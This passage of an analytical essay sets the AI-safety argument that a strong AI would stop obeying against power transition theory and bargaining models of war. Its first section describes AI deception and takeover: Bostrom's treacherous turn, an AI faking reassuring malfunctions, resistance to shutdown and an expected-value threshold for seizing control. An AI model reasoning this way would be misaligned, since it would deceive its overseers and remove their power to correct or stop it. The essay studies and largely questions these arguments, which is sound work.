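# Power shifts between states, and between rulers and soldiers, as an analogy for AI defection

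## The argument that a stronger AI would stop obeying

Developers expect AI systems to follow instructions, accept correction and stop when an operator switches them off. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, here called the flip argument, this obedience may last only while the system is weak. On this view, an AI with its own goals complies while it would probably lose a conflict with the people in charge of it, and resists once its chance of winning is high enough.

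Two kinds of relationship in human history resemble the one in the argument. Rising states have sometimes fought more powerful states and sometimes overtaken them peacefully. Armies, palace guards and colonial regiments have had the means to overthrow the people they served, and some did, while others kept obeying. Political scientists have modeled both kinds of relationship and collected data on them. How far that work applies to AI depends on exactly what the flip argument claims.

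### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known version of the argument is a story in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as engineers make them smarter, so the public concludes that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves more reassuringly as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and it causes a catastrophe. Bostrom calls this reversal a treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts remaking the world to suit its own values.

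Researchers' tests cannot distinguish an AI that would never turn on them from one that would if it became strong enough but behaves well until then. Good conduct by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, though this does not make any particular well-behaved system likely to be dangerous.

Bostrom warns against reading the model too narrowly. His variations include one in which the AI expects the programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, so it accepts termination, or even malfunctions in some reassuring way that leads the engineers to trust the next design more. In another, the AI's early obedience is sincere. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and good work is the only way it can do that until it becomes clever enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

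"Strong enough" can also mean different things. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists an AI's ability to take things by force separately from its ability to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. An AI that couldn't take anything by force might still be able to keep itself running.

### Principals, subordinates and the off switch

A principal is a party that gives orders and expects obedience, such as a king, a government or the humans who run an AI system. A subordinate acts on those orders. A subordinate defects when it deliberately refuses or acts against the principal's control. Defection ranges from blocking a shutdown to seizing power. A soldier who misunderstands an order has not defected, and neither has an AI that tries to do a task and gets it wrong.

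A misaligned subordinate has goals that conflict with what the principal wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) points out that writers on AI define the term differently. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, Joe Carlsmith to unintended behaviour that stems from problems with a system's objectives, and Leonard Dung to any system whose goals differ from the ones its designers wanted it to have. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already have an undesirable goal, but nobody expects it to overthrow a government for that reason. The flip argument therefore needs a conflict of goals big enough to be worth fighting over, and an AI can be misaligned without having one.

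Shutdown gets so much attention because it is the principal's last means of control. Operators who dislike what a system does can switch it off, or retrain it until its goals change. A system that still has a goal to reach has a reason to object, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers call means such as survival and money convergent instrumental goals, because they help with a very wide range of final aims.

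### The choice as an inequality

Suppose an AI must choose between complying and one particular plan of resistance. Let p be its chance of success. S is the value it puts on the outcome if resistance succeeds, and F the value if resistance fails. The acts that resistance requires have a cost k by the AI's own lights, and C is the value of complying. ("Value" here just summarises which outcomes the system's behaviour favours, with no claim about feelings.) The AI resists if

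p·S + (1 − p)·F − k > C

The left side averages success and failure by their likelihood and subtracts the cost of trying. Moving everything without a p to the right gives p·(S − F) > C + k − F. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, S − F is positive, and dividing by it gives a threshold:

p > p* = (C + k − F) / (S − F)

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and resisting subtracts 0.05 from the AI's payoff whether or not it succeeds. The threshold p* is then C + 0.05, where C is the AI's payoff from complying. An AI that gets 0.6 from complying resists once its chance of success passes 0.65, and one that gets 0.8 resists only above 0.85. If C is 1, the threshold is 1.05, which no probability can reach, so the AI keeps complying however strong it becomes.

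The last case illustrates a general rule that the AI never gains by resisting when C + k is at least as large as S, whatever the value of F. Making failure worse does postpone resistance. With F at −1 instead of 0, the threshold for the AI that gets 0.6 from complying rises from 0.65 to 0.825. But no punishment, however harsh, can raise a threshold from below 1 to above it, because an AI that is certain to win is never punished. A principal who relies on deterrence alone must therefore stay strong enough that resistance might fail. What the subordinate gets from obeying, and what it is unwilling to do, still count against resisting even when it is certain to win.

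C also depends on what the principal is about to do. If the operators are about to switch the AI off, complying may be worth no more to it than failing. In that case C falls to 0, and the chance of victory above which the AI resists drops from 0.65 in ordinary service to 0.05. For Bostrom's self-sacrificing AI, however, C stays high through the shutdown because the AI expects a successor to carry on with its goals.

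An AI whose strength is growing may obey well past the point at which it would rebel under the one-shot formula, because the value of complying today includes the value of being able to resist later. Take the AI with C = 0.6 and a current chance of success of 0.7. Resisting now is worth 0.65 to it, which is more than complying for good. But if it expects a chance of 0.9 next year, resisting then is worth 0.85, so it has reason to obey for another year. An AI that expects to grow weaker, for example because a better model is about to replace it, has no such reason to wait.

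Added strength changes more than p. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes that a more capable AI depends less on human labour and institutions, and that any given loss humans can impose on it shrinks relative to what it can produce. Either change would make resistance more attractive even if the odds of success stayed the same. The paper does not derive these assumptions.

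### Carlsmith's conditions

An inequality like this applies only to a system that weighs options. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) lists the conditions that must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. They concern the AI's agency, the content of its goals and its incentives. He adds that the list also fits smaller acts of defection, such as an AI interfering with its shutdown or copying itself out of its operators' reach.

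Agency means that the AI can search over plans, choose among them and carry them out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to write a decent business plan without choosing its own words by predicting their consequences. The AI must also stay coherent long enough to finish what it starts, and its search must include plans for taking over. People usually pursue everyday goals, such as getting coffee, without considering whether ruling the world would help secure them.

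The AI's goals must also be at least partly about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee in five minutes gains nothing from a conquest that takes longer. Carlsmith thinks companies will build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant has to plan and get results. He regards the time horizon as a weak point in the classic case. A system built to make money over the next year needs to care about next year, which is far short of caring about the whole future of the universe.

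That leaves incentives, where Carlsmith names five factors. They correspond closely to the terms of the inequality:

- Non-takeover satisfaction is C. It is the value the AI places on what Carlsmith calls the best benign alternative, the option it likes most among those that involve no seizure of power.
- Ambition is S, the value it places on the world after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is k. It covers aversion to the lying, stealing or killing that the plan requires.
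- Take-over success probability is p.
- Failed-takeover aversion is the dislike of worlds in which the attempt fails, and it sets F.

Carlsmith attaches inhibition to the branches in which the plan succeeds, whereas the inequality counts k whether or not it succeeds. Counting k only on success would lower the threshold at C = 0.6 slightly, from 0.65 to 0.63.

Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, a revised version from February 2025, illustrates the scheme with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. Success brings about $10 million and a life on the run under another name, and failure may bring the police. On the scale used above, if a successful theft is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and her scruples count 0.05 against trying, the attempt is worth 0.45 to her. She goes ahead only if her present job and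 life are worth less than that. Many employees would value their present job and life more highly, and most of them also have scruples that would count for more than 0.05.

Carlsmith thinks AI safety has concentrated too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and controls that could contain an AI with the worst possible motives. Most human obedience falls between these extremes, because societies keep crime down both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

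### How much rests on an easy takeover

Carlsmith uses the framework mainly to restate the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. He thinks the argument depends very heavily on the premise that for some AIs a takeover will be easy, almost sure to succeed, and possible by many routes.

The inequality shows how heavily the argument depends on that premise. If p is close to 1, the term for failure becomes negligible. If many routes to power are available, the AI can pick one that its scruples don't cover, so k shrinks towards 0. Only S > C remains, which holds if the AI prefers ruling the world to its best peaceful option even slightly. Bostrom describes an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9 per cent sure, so that C is 0.999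 and S is 1. If p is 1 and k is 0, the AI does better by taking over. But if the attempt carries a 1 per cent risk that the AI is shut down and the paperclip destroyed, resistance is worth 0.99, which is less than the AI already has.

Even the condition S > C may not hold. Carlsmith points out that S depends on the takeover actually available to the AI. Someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom may not want one they first have to bomb flat. An AI can also have several goals at once, and a person who wants a paperclip and a week with their family will not spend a month on hacking and conquest to be surer of the paperclip. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that a still more powerful AI could get the kingdom intact and the family week as well. Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress came very fast,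 but far from obvious, since many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then and some would be guarding against it.

Formal work on the subject has mostly not addressed agents that have a limited chance of gaining power and much to lose if they fail. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models agents that maximise expected utility and whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney finds that power is useful to such agents in a precise sense, but that many options cannot be ranked by power until something is known about the goals. His prediction is firmest for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would tempt most of them unless their alternatives were already very good or the drawbacks severe. For AIs in a world of many agents where none can hope for such power, he thinks we may be able to predict little about their behaviour from the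 usefulness of power. He leaves for later work the question of how often agents would seek power when their chances are limited and failure would be very bad for them, and the flip argument depends on the answer.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives a threshold for when an AI would confront humans, but it assumes that confrontation always succeeds. In its model, an AI receives one unit of reward per step and values each step at 99 per cent of the one before. If humans shut it down with a probability of 1 per cent per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus any reward lost in the attempt, so the AI seizes control if that loss is below 48.75 units. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent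 it. The result is considerably weaker if confrontation can fail. Suppose a failed attempt means immediate shutdown and every attempt loses one unit of reward. The AI then seizes control only if 99p − 1 > 50.25, where p is its chance of success. This requires p to be above about 0.52, which is still a worrying threshold.

Saklakov also relies on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad disputes. Turner and colleagues compare an agent's options under every way of reshuffling its rewards, and show that most reshufflings favour the choice that keeps more future states within reach. Shutdown leads only to itself, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can roam freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method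 implies that most agents will enter and stay. Either the danger is absurdly easy to fix, or counting options reveals little about what a given agent will do. The method is weak because counting possible reward functions does not show which ones training will produce.

Thorstad's more general objection is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In the terms used here, his p is 1 and his k is large. A defender of the flip argument has to explain why an AI's k would be small, and Thorstad finds the existing explanations weak. He grants that training does produce systems with faulty goals, but says the known examples are mostly very simple systems whose faults fall far short of indifference to human disempowerment.

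People who accept the whole framework can still disagree widely about C. In the comments under Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI that does not share human values could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy a huge number of paperclips. He argues that war, by contrast, is wasteful, that other AIs would also fight back, and that the AI could lose everything if it failed. He adds that as takeover gets easier its benefits may fall relative to compromise, presumably because a weak opponent concedes more, in which case C rises along with p. Another commenter puts the value of the benign options very close to zero, since he expects almost no overlap between the AI's values and ours and doubts that humans could credibly promise it a share of the future. Neither commenter offers a measurement of C, though the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.07 if C falls from 0.8 to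 0.02.

### Why rising states and armed servants

Barnett's one empirical argument is that if powerful parties with different values always had reason to seize control from one another, history would contain far more attempts than it does. Historians and political scientists have studied this record at length.

Each comparison has something the other lacks. No authority can hold a rising state to its promises, and its growth is often visible decades ahead, so both sides can act on where the balance is heading. But a rising state is usually nobody's subordinate. A palace guard is a subordinate that takes orders and pay and stands armed beside the person it protects. Political scientists speak of a guardianship dilemma, since a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. But a guard's strength need not grow steadily the way an AI's does in the flip argument.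 Evidence from both comparisons can bear on every term of the inequality.

| Term | Evidence from rising states | Evidence from armies and guards |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | Relative economic and military strength | Numbers, closeness to the ruler, whether other units join in |
| S, value of success | What victorious challengers gained | What usurpers gained, and how long they kept it |
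| F, value of failure | The fate of defeated challengers | The punishment of failed plotters and mutineers |
| k, cost of the acts required | Losses in war, whoever wins | Oaths, loyalties, unwillingness to fire on comrades |
| C, value of complying | Trade, security and standing under the existing order | Pay, privileges, promotion, prospects after service |

Strength is the easiest of these to observe, so it tends to get the most attention. The most informative cases are those in which the subordinate could almost certainly have won. If it obeyed anyway, it must have had a high C, a high k or a low S. Cases of failure and near-failure are more relevant to weaker AIs, whose incentives Carlsmith thinks matter a great deal because people may rely on their work to make later systems safe. History is less informative about agency and goal content. Governments and soldiers already make plans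 and care about the future, so comparing AIs with them assumes two of the three things that Carlsmith requires.

International relations scholars also apply their theories to AI as a resource that states use against each other. Power transition theory, which deals with the strongest state and the rising state that may contest its position, traces national power to population, economic output and political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's website that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that AI affects these inputs and so may alter the rivalry between the United States and China, the challenger. In the flip argument, the AI itself takes the place of the rising state. The theory applies there only if it can predict when a rising party will fight. Power transition theorists long ago decided that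 strength was not enough to predict this, and added dissatisfaction with the existing order as a second condition.

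## Power transition theory and the record of rising states

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958) to explain the great wars that decide which state leads the international system. He argued that these wars become likely when a rising state draws level with the strongest state and dislikes the order that state upholds.

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid. The dominant power, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and later the United States, is at the top. The other great powers are just below it, and the middle and small powers are further down. The dominant power and its supporters built the existing order and get most of its benefits.

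In *The War Ledger* (1981, first published in 1980), Organski and Kugler argue that states move up the pyramid of international power mainly by growing from within. Because countries develop at different times, a populous country that industrialises late can gain quickly on one that has already matured. For example, a challenger might start with half the dominant power's output and grow by 6 per cent a year while the dominant power grows by 2 per cent. It would reach 80 per cent of the dominant power's output after about 12 years and overtake it after 18. After 24 years the formerly dominant power would have 80 per cent of the challenger's output, so rough parity would last more than a decade.

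A state that rises late also finds that others have already designed the international order and divided its benefits. The dominant power is seldom willing to give it more than a small share. If the rising state expects to keep growing, it may come to think that it would gain much more by being first. A rising state that does well under the existing rules has much less reason to fight. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that Organski foresaw China's rise but was cautious about whether it would lead to war with the United States.

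The older balance-of-power theory holds that peace depends on rival camps being about equally strong. It assumes that every state tries to maximise its power and attacks when it has a clear advantage. It also assumes that a state can't do much to increase its own strength at home, which makes alliances the main way to restore the balance. In power transition theory, by contrast, a large gap keeps the peace, because the weaker side can't hope to win and the stronger side already has the order it wants. The likely aggressor is the weaker side when it is catching up.

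### The test in The War Ledger

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested these predictions on the great powers from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s. They counted only all-out wars with a great power on each side, and four qualified: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. The archived dataset, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (1986), has a separate file of international conflicts in which major powers actively took part.

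They measured power by gross national product and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output. Their main result concerns the contenders, the handful of states strong enough to compete for first place. Each case is a pair of contenders observed over about twenty years.

| Pair of contenders | Cases | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
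| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

Every war between contenders coincided with one overtaking the other. None occurred when contenders were equal in power but neither was overtaking the other, which counts against the view that parity is dangerous in itself. But half of the overtakings passed without a major war, so knowing only that one contender was about to pass another was not enough to predict whether they would fight.

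The sample is very small. If the five cases of war had been spread at random among the twenty cases, all five would have fallen among the ten overtakings about 1.6 per cent of the time. That is fair evidence that overtaking matters. The evidence that inequality prevents war is much weaker, since five randomly placed cases of war would all have fallen outside the four unequal pairs 28 per cent of the time. Both figures treat the cases as independent, and they aren't. Only four wars qualified, so at least two of the five warring pairs come from the same war, and alliances drew several pairs into the world wars together. The true probability of a fluke is therefore higher than 1.6 per cent.

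The table also omits half of the theory, because it covers output and war but not whether the overtaking state was dissatisfied. The natural explanation for the five peaceful overtakings is that the overtaking states were content, but the table can't confirm this.

Organski and Kugler also report that, in less than two decades, defeated countries recovered to where they would have been without the war. They call this the phoenix factor. A government could therefore lose a major war without permanently weakening its country, although its leaders might not survive the defeat.

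### Before or after overtaking

In Organski's original version, the challenger attacked before it caught up. The 1980 results seemed to show that the wars came after the overtaking, and scholars have argued about the order ever since. A challenger that attacks early gives up the better odds it would have later. If war comes after the overtaking, the challenger is already the stronger side, so the claim that the weaker side attacks no longer applies to it. The declining power might instead start a preventive war to avoid bargaining from weakness later, but that would make the defender of the existing order the aggressor.

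DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the whole research programme by a standard taken from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A programme is progressive if changes to its theory generate new, testable predictions, and degenerating if they merely protect the theory from contrary evidence. DiCicco and Levy found the programme progressive on the whole, and counted among its improvements Douglas Lemke's extension of the theory to regional hierarchies, each with its own dominant power. But they saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars begin, who starts them and how a power shift leads to war.

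The date when one state overtakes another can depend on small differences in economic estimates. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Germany's output in 1913 about 6 per cent above Britain's, after four decades in which it had grown roughly one percentage point a year faster. At that pace Germany passed Britain around 1907, and an error of 5 per cent in either country's output would move the date by about five years. If the German figure were 5 per cent too high and the British one 5 per cent too low, Germany would still have been behind in 1913 and would have caught up only after the First World War began.

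The order of overtaking and war also changes if one counts allies. Germany alone had probably passed Britain by 1914, but Germany and Austria-Hungary together still produced far less than Britain, France and Russia. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) concludes from a statistical analysis that a state's capabilities must include the support it can expect from allies. Declining powers often seek allies to offset their decline, so the real transition may come some time after the challenger has moved ahead in domestic strength. A war can therefore come after the challenger overtakes its rival in national output but before its coalition overtakes the rival's.

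### When each side would choose to fight

Kim and Morrow also built a formal model of the decision to go to war. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes on a Florida State University mathematics site, explains it using a dispute over territory. Time runs from −1 to 1, and the rising side is weaker before time 0, equal at 0 and stronger afterwards. At any moment it can demand a better division of the territory. The declining side can then give way or resist, and war breaks out only if it resists.

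A war fixes the division of the territory for the rest of the period. If both sides are neutral about risk, a war at time t gives the rising side an average share of

1/2 + γt/6

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how fast the balance shifts. A declining side that gives way instead has to keep giving way, because its position only gets worse. Its share at each later date falls to what a war at that date would have left it. Fighting now would lock in a better division, and for the declining side this is worth γ(1 − t)²/12 over the remaining time. It resists as long as that gain exceeds w, the cost of war.

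With γ at 0.6 and the cost of war, w, at 0.05, the declining side resists until exactly time 0, when the two sides are equal. If w is only a quarter as large, the declining side resists until time 0.5, well after the other side has passed it. If w is a little over twice as large (0.1125), the declining side starts conceding at time −0.5.

The rising side knows that concessions are coming, so it has to decide whether to wait for them. Suppose they begin at time 0 and war costs the rising side 0.05 too. A war at the start would give it 40 per cent of the territory on average. Holding that share for two units of time, minus the cost of war, is worth 0.75. Waiting gives it its present share for one unit of time and then concessions worth 0.55. If it now holds 30 per cent, waiting is worth 0.85, so it keeps the peace even though an immediate war would on average get it more land. If it holds only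 10 per cent, waiting is worth 0.65, so it attacks at the start, when it is weakest.

The example gives a reason for Organski's original order of events: a rising state may fight early, at poor odds, because the years of waiting are so unattractive. The cut-off here is a present share of 20 per cent. Above that, the value of getting stronger later outweighs anything a war could bring now. Similarly, an AI that expects better odds next year has reason to obey for another year.

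Kim and Morrow find that the rising side is more willing to fight if it is readier to take risks, is less satisfied with the status quo and expects to suffer less from a war. Slow growth also makes it more willing, because it gains less by waiting. These results come partly from numerical checks over values they regard as typical, and they do not hold for some extreme values. Fast growth encourages the rising side to wait but makes the declining side resist for longer, so the model gives no simple reason to expect fast risers to be the most warlike.

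The effect of the declining side's attitude to risk is harder to determine. The lecture notes replace Kim and Morrow's formula for its preferences with a similar one that treats the two sides symmetrically. Over much of the range, this reverses the prediction, so that more caution makes the declining side give way sooner rather than hold out longer. Neither formula is obviously the right one.

Parity has no special importance in this model. A foreseeable shift that takes a state from weakness to 70 per cent of its rival's capabilities should affect its demands in the same way as one that takes it to 100 or 130 per cent. Kim and Morrow also doubt that grievances could build up over decades until they cause a war, since a dominant power that sees the shift coming should grant the challenger's demands as the challenger rises. If both sides expected the war to be enormous, that expectation should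 deter them.

One account explains the largest wars as small wars that spread. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Other powers joined each war because their own interests were at stake. On this account, a power transition can start a war, but the war's size depends on how many other disputes are connected to the first one. This seriously weakens great wars as evidence about conflict between two parties, because the decision to attack Serbia or Poland was not simply a decision to fight for first place in the world.

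### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known book on this subject is *Destined for War* (2017) by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Allison named "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. He identified sixteen cases since about 1500 in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a resurgent Germany since the 1990s.

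Allison's twelve out of sixteen is a higher rate than the five out of ten in Organski and Kugler's table, but the two counts measure different things, because Allison does not require the rising state to catch up. He includes the war between Japan and the United States, although the American economy was several times the size of Japan's in 1941. That war is better evidence about dissatisfaction than about parity. The United States had cut off Japan's oil a few months before Pearl Harbor, and Japan's leaders thought they would lose their empire if they accepted American terms. Japan was already the weaker state, and its leaders expected its position to get worse.

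The cases also overlap, with the Second World War counted twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Nine of the ten cases before the twentieth-century Anglo-American one ended in war, but only three of the last six did, and neither of the two that began after 1945 did. The overall average of 75 per cent does not show this decline. Nuclear weapons may account for some of it. If so, the older cases are a poor guide to rivals who can destroy each other.

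Peaceful cases are harder to count than wars, because a war is clear evidence of a serious conflict between two states. Japan's economy passed the Soviet Union's during the Cold War, and hardly anyone remembers it as a confrontation. If historians include a peaceful rise only when it caused a famous rivalry, their list will make rising powers look more dangerous than they are.

In *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Steve Chan criticises both Allison and power transition scholars, partly for presentism, which means letting present concerns shape how they read the past. Xinru Ma and David Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), found that nearly all the cases in the power transition literature are European and date from after the 1820s. Scholars have analysed the Anglo-German rivalry most often. It is risky to generalise from so few rivalries to all states, let alone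 to parties that aren't states.

Allison answers several of these complaints in an appendix to his book. He denies that he thinks war is inevitable and points to the four cases that did not end in war. He also does not claim that war is most likely at a particular moment in a transition, so the dispute over timing does not affect his argument. He responds to the complaint about selection by saying that he tried to include every case since 1500 in which a rising power challenged a major ruling one, rather than a sample, and he invites others to propose cases he missed.

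A complete list can't be an unrepresentative sample, but whether the list is complete depends on a judgement about which states were "rising", which were "ruling" and what counted as a challenge. Requiring the rising state to have actually overtaken the ruling one would exclude Japan in 1941, while including any large change in relative output would add many peaceful cases. Allison's count is reasonable evidence that shifts of power among leading states have often been dangerous, but the figure of 75 per cent should be given little weight as an estimate of how dangerous the next one will be.

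### Measuring dissatisfaction

Power transition theory uses a rising state's dissatisfaction to explain why some overtakings led to war and others didn't. This explanation can easily become circular, as when a researcher calls Germany dissatisfied because it went to war with Britain in 1914 and the United States satisfied because it overtook Britain peacefully. Every peaceful overtaking would then involve a satisfied state by definition, so none could count against the theory. To predict which overtakings will lead to war, a researcher has to measure dissatisfaction before the outcome and independently of it.

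Woosang Kim did this in the early 1990s by comparing alliances. If a challenger has defence pacts with the same states as the dominant power, he treats it as broadly content with the order, and if it has quite different partners, as dissatisfied. He used a rank correlation called tau-b. Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed another score, S, in 1999, which in its simplest form is

S = 1 − 2 × (total difference in alliance commitments) / (largest possible difference)

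Commitments to each state run from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact. Suppose there are ten other states, so the largest possible total difference is 30. The dominant power has defence pacts with three of them and the challenger with two others. Their commitments differ by 15 in total, half the maximum, so S is 0. S ranges from −1, when the two states' alliances differ as much as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

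The score is an improvement on judging by results because it is easy to calculate for any year before a war, but it is only loosely linked to dissatisfaction. Two states with no allies at all get a perfect score of 1, even if they loathe each other. The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't show which of the two wants to change the order. Governments also choose allies partly because they expect to fight. A state might ally against Britain because it disliked the order, or only because it expected a war for some other reason. In the second case, the measure would predict war even if dissatisfaction played no part.

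In 1996, Lemke and Suzanne Werner tried a different indicator, unusually fast growth in a challenger's military spending. They reasoned that a state content with its place would have little need for such a build-up. But arms also make a state more likely to win. When a build-up comes before a war, it is hard to tell whether the state fought because it was unhappy or because it had become stronger, which is the distinction the indicator was meant to draw.

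A good measure of dissatisfaction would have to account for the Cold War. The Soviet Union had its own alliance system, armed itself heavily and rejected much of the order the United States had built. It was deeply dissatisfied on any of these measures, yet it never fought the United States directly. Power transition theorists can correctly reply that Soviet economic output never came close to parity. But the two countries were roughly equal in nuclear weapons from the 1970s, and if power is measured that way, theorists have to explain the peace by how destructive a war would have been.

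Dissatisfaction is still a meaningful idea. In Kim and Morrow's model it is the share of the disputed goods that the rising side holds now, and it clearly affects what a rational state would do. But historians can observe guns, output and treaties much more easily than how much a government values what it already has.

### Parity and dissatisfaction in the inequality

Parity corresponds only roughly to p, the chance that resistance succeeds. Organski and Kugler found that predicting who wins a war requires knowing how well each government can mobilise its resources, so two states with equal output may have very unequal chances of winning.

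Dissatisfaction corresponds to a low value of complying (C) relative to the value of success (S). A state that is doing quite well can still be dissatisfied if it expects first place to bring far more. C also includes what the state expects to receive later. In Kim and Morrow's model, a rising state with a modest share today may be content to wait because it foresees large concessions.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and trying subtracts 0.05 either way. A party with an even chance of winning then resists only if C is below 0.45. If overtaking raises a party's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, the cut-off for C rises from 0.35 to 0.55. Overtaking therefore changes the decision of a party whose C lies between those two values. A party with a C of 0.7 stays peaceful before and after overtaking, while one with a C of 0.2 had reason to fight even before it. This would explain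 why so many overtakings happen peacefully, and why some states attack when they are plainly weaker.

The flip argument relies on p rising far past parity, until it is close to 1. At that level the cut-off for C is close to 0.95 in this example, and only a very contented party would hold back. The record of rising states provides little evidence about such extreme advantages, since great powers seldom fought one another with victory nearly assured. It does provide evidence against assuming that obedience or peace ends when the two sides become equal or when one pulls ahead.

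The stronger party also controls much of C. A dominant power that sees a challenger coming can offer it more trade, territory or influence, and a peaceful settlement would spare both of them the damage of a war. Yet five of the ten overtakings in Organski and Kugler's table coincided with war. Low satisfaction at parity therefore needs its own explanation. Either the dominant power misjudged what the challenger would accept, or it could have reached a settlement but did not trust it to last.

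## Why shifting power can lead rational parties to fight

Two governments can both want to avoid a war, agree about who would probably win, and still fight. Bargaining theory explains how this can happen even though both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division of territory the war ends in, and so avoid the deaths and destruction.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates why war between rational parties is puzzling with two players who have $100 to divide. They can agree on any split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon concludes that a good explanation of a war must show why the two sides missed all the deals that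 both would have preferred. Showing that a government expected to gain from the war is not enough.

### The bargaining range

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a one-round version in which states A and B bargain over territory worth 1. A wins a war with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so it refuses any smaller share. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most it will let A have is

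1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + d

The shares between these two limits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, it runs from 0.72 to 0.92. The range moves but stays 0.2 wide, because its width is the value that a war would destroy. Even if A is certain to win, B could keep up to a fifth of the territory, because a war to take it would destroy that much.

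According to power transition theory, war becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity. In this model, parity and dissatisfaction aren't enough to cause a war. Suppose A has an even chance of winning but holds only 0.3 of the territory. A war is worth 0.4 to A, so A would rather fight than keep that share. But B would rather let A hold up to 0.6 of the territory than fight, so B cedes some territory and there is no war.

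Two sides can end up at war because they disagree about who would win. If both of Fearon's players are sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. They could try to correct the mistake by talking, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can trust the other's claims.

Powell accepts that such uncertainty matters but thinks it explains some conflicts badly. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually had a good idea of each other's strength. Britain's path to war in 1939 is also hard to explain this way, because the British government became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty alone had caused the war, learning his demands should have helped Britain meet them.

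Another possible explanation for war is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Powell replies that the two sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for the prize, with each side's chance in the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as one kind of commitment problem, in which a deal better than fighting exists but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

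### Adding a second round

Promises matter most when the balance of power is about to change. Branislav Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) uses a model much like Powell's, except that A and B lose fixed amounts, c_A and c_B, if they fight, whereas in Powell's model war destroys a fraction of the territory. The bargaining range in a single round then runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

Now suppose there are two rounds and the territory is worth 1 in each. A's chance of winning a war is p_H in round one and falls to p_L in round two, so A is the declining side and B the rising side. A war settles ownership for all remaining rounds, and each side incurs its cost of fighting once.

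If A fights at once, it can expect 2p_H − c_A. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole territory in round one, which is worth 1. In round two B will concede no more than p_L + c_B, because it could do better than that by fighting. War is therefore unavoidable if

2p_H − c_A > 1 + p_L + c_B

or, with the terms rearranged,

p_H + (p_H − p_L) > 1 + c_A + c_B

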